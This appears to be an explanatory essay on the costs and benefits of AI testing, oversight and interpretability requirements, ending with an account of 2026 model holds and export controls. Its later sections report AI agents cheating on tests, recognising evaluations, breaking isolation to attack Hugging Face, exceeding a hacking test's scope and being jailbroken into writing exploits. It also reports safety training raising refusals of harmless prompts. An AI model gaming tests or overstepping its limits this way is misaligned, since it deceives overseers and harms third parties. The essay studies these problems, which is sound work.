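# Testing, human oversight and interpretability requirements for AI: what they add in safety and what they cost in performance

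## What the requirements are and what they can cost

Safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are conditions that a system has to meet before or while people use it. The four that matter most here are time for testing before release, human oversight of what the system does, a model that people can understand, and a proof or statistical bound on how it fails. Each can prevent harm, but it can also delay a system, slow it down, make it perform worse or cost money. The size of these drawbacks depends partly on how well the rule is written.

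Pre-deployment testing checks a system's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release or use. For example, a shop might spend two weeks asking its new customer-service chatbot awkward questions before customers can reach it. In a staged release, a few vetted users get access first, and access widens as evidence of safety accumulates. The shop might open the chatbot to fifty regular customers, then to everyone else a month later.

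Human oversight takes two forms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, an e-mail assistant drafts a reply but cannot send it until the user presses "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a driver supervises a car that steers itself.

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. For example, a loan officer can work through a credit scorecard on paper, adding points for a steady income and subtracting points for missed payments. People cannot follow how a black-box model reaches an output, even if they have full access to the model. The large chatbots are black boxes in this sense. Engineers can use a separate method to explain an output afterwards, but this post-hoc explanation may not match what the model did.

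A safety guarantee is a mathematical proof or statistical bound showing that a stated kind of failure cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate. A lift manufacturer might prove that its control software never opens the doors between floors. The guarantee covers only the stated failure, so this proof would not show that the cable will hold.

Developers impose most of these requirements on themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. According to the report, most such risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. A government can bind every developer in its market. Customers can impose requirements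 only on their suppliers, but they can do so quickly. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a diagnostic system whose reasoning its doctors cannot follow.

### Four kinds of cost

People who argue about the drawbacks of safety requirements are often talking about different things. A requirement can delay a system's release, slow its operation, reduce its accuracy or capability, or take more money and staff, and a developer may face one of these effects without the others.

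Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished competition on performance, cost and date. Which kind matters most depends on the circumstances. He imagined a race in which the first to arrive takes everything, so a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In an economy that changes over decades, the same delay would hardly matter.

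Jan Leike drew similar lines in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, with figures from OpenAI's early language models. Turning GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions took about nine months of collecting human feedback, training and evaluation; by the time he wrote, the company could do it in three. That is delay. The money he put, as a rough guess, at 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. For lost capability he proposed a conversion into computing power. If the safer model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match the old quality, it uses twice the computation, a 100% tax. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the original computation, a 30% tax. (Leike's post says 40%, but that counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.)

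Testing mainly delays release. It also takes staff, but a system that passes unchanged runs as fast as it would have without the tests. Human approval mainly slows operation, because the system waits for a person each time, and it adds that person's wage. Having the person monitor the system and step in only when needed (a human "on the loop") still requires the wage but removes most of the waiting. The main risk of an interpretability requirement is lower accuracy, which arises only on tasks where simple models do worse. Proving a guarantee takes expert labour and often reduces what the system can do, because the builder may have to limit it to the situations that the proof covers.

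### The safety-performance curve

The safety-performance curve shows the best performance attainable at each level of safety with current knowledge. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* plots it for a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and four co-authors, but the curve is also useful when there is no competition. Suppose a bank wants an assistant that carries out honest customers' requests and blocks fraud. The figures in this example are invented.

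| Fraud attempts blocked | Honest requests completed, at best, today | The same, after a research advance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 93% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% |
| 99% | 70% | 86% |

The middle column shows today's curve. A bank that moves along it from 80% to 90% loses 5 points of performance, and going on to 99% loses another 17. Research, unlike goodwill, can reduce these losses by shifting the whole curve to the right-hand column. A bank that was blocking 90% and completing 87% can then block 99% and lose only one point of performance. It can also stay at 90% and gain four points, but fraudsters will get through as often as before. The second choice is an extreme case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer, cancelling part or all of the gain. Modeling Cooperation note that with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, the effect usually reduces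 the safety benefit without eliminating it, though rivalry between developers can make it stronger.

A bank can also end up below the curve. For example, if a regulator ordered the assistant to refuse every message containing the word "urgent", the rule might block 90% of fraud but leave only 60% of honest requests completed. The bank could have completed 87% at the same level of safety, so the rule would lower completion by 27 percentage points with no gain in safety over that alternative.

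Buck Shlegeris explains how such rules come about in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer that is itself worried about a risk will pick the measures that reduce it most per unit of cost, while one under outside pressure picks the measures that satisfy whoever is applying it. Lawmakers are further limited because they must choose measures in advance and favour ones that outsiders can verify. An over-strict rule can reduce both safety and performance. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) describes this in data security, where organisations that routinely classify data as more sensitive than it is lose research time and drive staff to workarounds that expose the data.

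The cost of a safeguard depends as much on how many actions it covers as on how strict it is. A safeguard that makes an action ten times as expensive raises the total cost by 900% if it covers every action, but by 9% if it covers one in a hundred. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* builds on this arithmetic and proposes reserving costly, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which works only if someone can identify those tasks.

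### The "alignment tax" and competitiveness

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. "Alignment" means getting the system to try to do what people want. Wiktionary traces the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano wanted a name for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in 2017 about the development time that alignment adds.

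The forum entry *Alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano saw to deal with the tax. Developers and governments can choose to accept it, alone or by agreement, or researchers can reduce it. On the bank's table, accepting the tax means moving down the middle column, and reducing it means reaching the right-hand one. In another reference entry, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

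*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system the safer way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Delay and development cost count under the first, and lost capability under the second. A proposal can fail one test and pass the other. In one of the eleven, people inspect a model at intervals during training for signs of deception. If training rarely yields a model transparent enough to pass, the proposal fails on training competitiveness, however good the models that do pass. Hubinger assesses competitiveness as well as safety because doing nothing is perfectly safe in the narrow sense but leaves the world with whatever AI everyone else builds.

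Researchers who train language models use "tax" more narrowly, for the drop in test scores after safety training. If $J_0$ is the score before and $J_1$ the score after, the tax is $\max(0, J_0 - J_1)$. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured it on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It compared two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the models safer also reduced their reasoning accuracy more, which looks like movement along a curve. Later work suggests that the curve was not fixed. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on one model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Five of their results, on scales from 0 to 100, show all three situations from the bank example.

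| Safety training | Safety | Capability (mathematics, coding, knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| TARS | 84.4 | 72.6 |
| STAR-1 | 87.2 | 68.7 |
| Alpha-Align | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| SAVeR² | 94.3 | 73.8 |

STAR-1 scores 2.8 points higher than TARS on safety but 3.9 points lower on capability. Alpha-Align scores lower than TARS on both. SAVeR² improves the trade-off between the two. At each training step, it compares the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. Where they conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning.

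Some of the tax remained, though. Sun and colleagues also measured how often a half-size version of the model refused harmless prompts, many of which only look dangerous. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 22.3% after, even with extra training to prevent such refusals. The capability score does not include these refusals.

Later versions of safeguards outside the model can also use less computation and refuse fewer harmless queries. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which filter the inputs and outputs of its Claude models, cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4% in the company's own evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to refusals of harmless queries. *Exstill* (2026) cites company figures that put the successor's use at roughly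 1% of computation and its refusals at 0.05% of harmless queries. The measurements come from different models and traffic, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain much of it.

### Why powerful black-box models pay the most

The safety tax can change as systems improve. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats it as a function of how capable the technology is, which covers both problems that researchers solve once and precautions that burden developers indefinitely. One reason to expect a high tax for today's frontier models is that nobody can list their behaviours in advance.

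If the loan scorecard asks six yes-or-no questions, only 64 different applications are possible, and a clerk can check them all in an afternoon. A chatbot that reads text in pieces, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can receive about $10^{47}$ different ten-piece messages.

There is no clear point at which testing is complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the behaviours that matter in deployment from those that tests have adequately covered. Tests may leave out tools, users or permissions that determine what happens in practice. Another week of testing narrows that gap by an unknown amount. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

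Developers respond partly by monitoring the system after release, which replaces a delay with a continuing expense. Whenever its Astra model is used with tools, OpenAI monitors it for signs of misaligned behaviour, and *Exstill* quotes the company as saying that this takes significant computing power.

Human review gets harder for the same reason. A reviewer of the scorecard can find the line where the points went wrong, but a reviewer of a black-box model has to judge a proposed action, perhaps with a post-hoc explanation, without knowing what produced it. Unlike "never opens the doors between floors", which is a precise statement about a small program, "never gives harmful advice" is a vague statement about billions of numbers that no engineer set by hand, so it usually can't be proved. A rule that requires an interpretable model instead may amount to a ban, because no interpretable model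 can do everything a frontier model does.

### The case against assuming a trade-off

Some people deny that safety requires any significant sacrifice. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a good set of pre-deployment tests costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 1.2%. Wilson adds that testing attracts customers by building trust, and concludes that "there is no tradeoff". Her case is strong on money, at least for tests of this kind, but her estimate doesn't cover how long they would delay a release, which could be two days or two months.

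Safety work can also improve the product directly, an effect called a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 65% of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Those are only opinions, but Leike gives a measured example. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback to follow instructions, and people on average preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

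Leike notes that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and competitors with fewer restrictions gained wider adoption. He does not claim that the restrictions caused this, since the products also differed in other ways. OpenAI thus had one safeguard that improved a product and another that made a product worse for some users, so a trade-off has to be shown for each safeguard separately.

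## Deciding how long to test before release

The main drawback of testing is the time it takes, so anyone who requires it has to decide when another week of testing is no longer worth the wait. That depends partly on which tests are left. Some finish in hours if the developer rents enough computers, while others take weeks whatever the budget.

### The test programme

Most testing programmes start with automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software gives to the model and scores. A developer can run thousands of these tasks at once and begin on unfinished versions of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests into three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

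Building a benchmark can take far longer than running it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168. Once the network is built, twelve runs can be done in parallel in about a day.

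In red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to do things it should refuse. Several teams can work in parallel, but each team's attempts build on its earlier ones. Better safeguards also slow the work. Between two generations of models, the time British government testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours.

Researchers run an "uplift" study to find out whether a beginner could do harm with the model's help, which neither kind of test shows. They randomly assign beginners to use either the model or only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. They need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. All 400 can work at once, but if the procedure takes six weeks,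 so does the study. A developer that can't wait that long has to study an earlier model and argue that the result also applies to the new one.

Safeguard tests come late because they need something close to the version that customers will use, and they can reveal problems for the developer to repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such repair. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with every safeguard on had refused throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection.

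Outside evaluators can do any of these tests alongside the developer's staff, but their access affects what they can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers), grey-box access (some view of the internals) and white-box access (a full view, with the ability to retrain). Deeper access can partly make up for a short timetable. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples to reach a statistically significant result.

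A testing programme takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Suppose benchmarks take three days, red-teaming two weeks and an uplift study six weeks, all starting together, and that a safeguard test, a repair and a retest then follow in turn, each taking a week. The programme lasts nine weeks. More computers would not shorten it, but running the uplift study beforehand on an earlier model would cut it to five weeks.

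### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 thus takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these trials take 5,000 hours, or 50 hours with 100 running at once. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so ruling out the same rate then takes about 47,000 trials. But 30,000 runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take more than six months, even with 100 running at once, and cost about $5 million.

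Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A model used a million times a day would fail about 100 times a day, and an attacker who can try 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator can require a bound like this before release, but the arithmetic holds only if the test trials are independent and resemble real use.

Test trials are seldom independent, because testers often write a few hundred scenarios and run each one many times, and a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. With $m$ runs per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ trials give roughly as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For 300 scenarios run 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 600 independent ones. If none of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about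 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. Adding new scenarios would lower this bound much more than repeating the existing ones.

It is harder to measure how realistic a test is. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy had no human defenders, cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections. A break-in there does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended company. OpenAI warns that results also depend on the tools and software around the model. A developer that tests with a poor set-up can therefore miss abilities that a customer later brings out with a better one.

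Models' ability to recognise tests also weakens the bound. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If only the other 4% of trials show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, 30,000 clean trials count as only 1,200, and the bound rises to 1 in 400. That figure is too high if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. It could also be too low if the model can suspect a test without writing so. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

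Some models also cheat on tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted runs with cheating. AISI treats its own counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some. Testers might resolve these problems by spending a week redesigning the tests, but not by running the same ones for another month.

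### When to stop

The developer should go on testing for as long as the expected harm avoided by another week exceeds the benefit lost by waiting. Let $q$ be the chance that the model still has a serious hidden flaw, $d$ the chance that a week's testing would find it, $H$ the harm avoided by finding it before release, and $B$ the benefit lost by a week's delay. Testing is worth continuing while

$$q \times d \times H > B$$

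If a week of testing finds no flaw, the probability that one exists falls from $q$ to $q(1-d)/(1-qd)$. In the following invented example, $q$ starts at 10%, $d$ is 30%, $H$ is $500 million and $B$ is $5 million.

| Week | Chance of a flaw at the start | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | $15.0m | $5m |
| 2 | 7.2% | $10.8m | $5m |
| 3 | 5.2% | $7.7m | $5m |
| 4 | 3.7% | $5.5m | $5m |
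| 5 | 2.6% | $3.9m | $5m |

The developer should test for four weeks and then release. If a rival is about to launch and each week of delay costs $12 million, it should stop after one week. If the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm itself, the first week of testing is worth $3 million to it, less than a week of delay costs, so it would choose not to test at all. This is the main argument for having someone other than the developer set the minimum testing period.

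The rule gives the wrong answer when a test produces no results until it ends. Judged week by week, a six-week uplift study never looks worthwhile, because the first five weeks produce no results. The developer has to weigh the study as a whole. If it had a 70% chance of finding the flaw, it would avoid $35 million in expected harm and lose $30 million in benefit, so it would be narrowly worth doing.

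These inputs are hard to estimate, especially $q$, but writing them down shows where people disagree. Two people who accept the rule can still want very different delays because one's estimate of the harm from a flaw is a hundred times the other's.

### The case of driverless cars

People have already debated how long to test driverless cars, with better data. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that driverless cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. It was therefore impractical to prove by driving alone, before release, that the cars would cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

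A year later, in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some, because people go on driving and crashing while the better car is in development. $B$ in the stopping rule therefore includes deaths. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread, which nobody could check in 2017.

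Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, took a middle course by releasing in stages, starting in a small area. In a 2025 paper, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The data are little use for comparing deaths alone, since human drivers at RAND's rate would have killed fewer than one person over that distance. Less severe crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. These are the company's own figures, but differences this large are hard to explain by the choice of comparison.

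Frontier models fit the pattern less well. They have no human equivalent to be compared with, as driverless cars do, and their worst outcomes are much more harmful than a crash. Waymo can take its cars off the road if they perform badly. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded, so downloadable models warrant longer testing.

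### Why tests fall behind the models

Developers also need tests for abilities that models do not have yet. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out what happens when they build too few. Their model puts all dangerous capabilities on a single scale. A function $r(y)$ gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level $y$, meaning how readily they detect that a system has reached it. The estimate of danger is the highest level that any test detects. With no false alarms, it can be too low but never too high. If the system's true level is $y_t$, the chance that the estimate comes out at $\hat{y}$ or lower is

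$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The chance of missing a danger threshold depends on how well testing covers the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. If sensitivity is 0.5 at every level and the system is five levels past the threshold, that chance is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. Bova and colleagues' illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and "high" sensitivity is four times "low". One unit of delay is the time models take to advance one level.

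| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| High at every level | Almost none | 0.5 |
| Low at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| High up to level 6, very low above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Low up to level 6, very low above | 40% | 1.27 |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because the last row excludes the many crossings that nobody notices. If the threshold lies above the point where good testing stops, the chance of missing a crossing exceeds 80%.

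Competition can produce that gap. In the paper's simulation, developers pay for good tests early on, then cut back as the rewards for releasing first grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look accurate. Then the models become too advanced for the tests, and the error jumps just past the threshold. Bova and colleagues assume this decline in spending, based on earlier models of technology races, so the simulation cannot show that competition causes it. But it does show why a good record so far is weak evidence that the tests will catch the next danger. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for worse dangers, and starting early, because a late start requires more money in less time.

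The Zero Energy test quickly became too easy to measure improvement. Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra now succeeds every time, so testers can no longer use the success rate to tell whether the next model is better.

### How much time testers get

Testing times had fallen sharply by 2025. In April of that year the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

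In a week or two, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. But longer access ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model can change so much in the meantime that the results describe a different version.

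Testing time before release has varied in 2026. SecureBio had 16 working days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its release on 17 November, close to the European norm. But the updated launch candidates arrived on 6 November and the final report was due a week later, so SecureBio had the least time to test the versions closest to the finished product. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Government reviews and company holds delayed some other models.

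### When tests cause harm

A test of dangerous abilities can itself do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. When agents share tips, their runs also can't be counted as independent trials.

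In an AISI hacking test that month, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, but has since stopped doing so. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called the incident serious. OpenAI reports another case in which an outside tester mistakenly connected a simulated network to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

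When developers decide whether to test for another week, they should subtract the harm they expect the testing to cause from the harm they expect it to prevent. The expected harm from testing is close to zero for a chatbot that answers questions. For agents that can hack and have their safeguards off, it may be large enough to justify delaying the tests until the test environment is secure. That delay adds to the timetable, and so does working out afterwards what happened. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

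### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside the company can prepare tests while the model is still in training, instead of waiting for access a few weeks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements in late 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish.

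In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the measures that control them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

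Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. She adds that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

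Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is allowed to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish results about it. Those findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If they show that a model needs more testing, the committee will know before release, but customers and regulators may not.

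## How reviews and company holds delayed models in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government held back frontier models for between two weeks and about four months. Testing caused only some of these delays. Companies also lost time to a trade order and to work on protecting models from theft, neither of which a testing requirement would cause.

### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic planned to release its Claude Mythos model widely in February but held it for four months while it built protection against misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this account in October, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so the delay lasted 101 to 128 days, depending on the planned day in February.

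Outsiders learned of the hold only in April, when Anthropic announced the model and its decision not to release it. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's skill at breaking into software. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, quotes the company's claim that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that roughly 50 partners did get access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. They joined Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing such flaws before attackers could find them. An unauthorised group also reached Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

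Anthropic ended the hold by releasing one underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless ones too, to leave a margin for error. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, and concedes that this causes real problems with customers.

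Big Technology asked whether Anthropic was citing danger to hide a shortage of the computing power needed to serve the public. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi took Anthropic's word, arguing that a false claim would quickly have backfired with so many large technology and security firms involved. That is a good reason to believe the model was dangerous. But Anthropic could also have been short of computing power, so safety concerns may explain only part of the four-month delay.

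### The voluntary 30-day review

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of frontier models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Under the order, federal agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while its model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government.

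The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order sets no length for the partner stage. The delay to a model depends on when the review starts. In the nine-week testing programme described earlier, a 30-day review that began in the first week would end before the six-week uplift study did and add no delay. If the government waited for the final safeguards before starting, the same review would lengthen the programme by almost half.

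Trump had backed away from an earlier draft in May. Tom's Hardware and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, report that the draft gave the government 90 days for its review. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than the nine-week programme.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a beginner make a pathogen, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would not qualify. The benchmark is secret, so developers cannot train a model to pass it. They also cannot run it themselves, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. The law firm Cooley contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

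The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the government about both models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models, or to let any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

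The directive was an export control, which governs who may receive a technology, rather than a testing requirement, which governs what a developer must find out before release. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

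The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

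The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June, after 14 days, and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after its users had spent 19 days without access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

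In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Since the technique had exposed only what Anthropic calls routine defensive work, the company gave up some usefulness for a small gain in safety.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which is an interested party. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outsiders could not easily check that either, because, as thezvi's *AI #172* notes, the government had recently told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. Still, Anthropic named the models that it said could do the same work, and anyone with access to them could have tried to disprove this.

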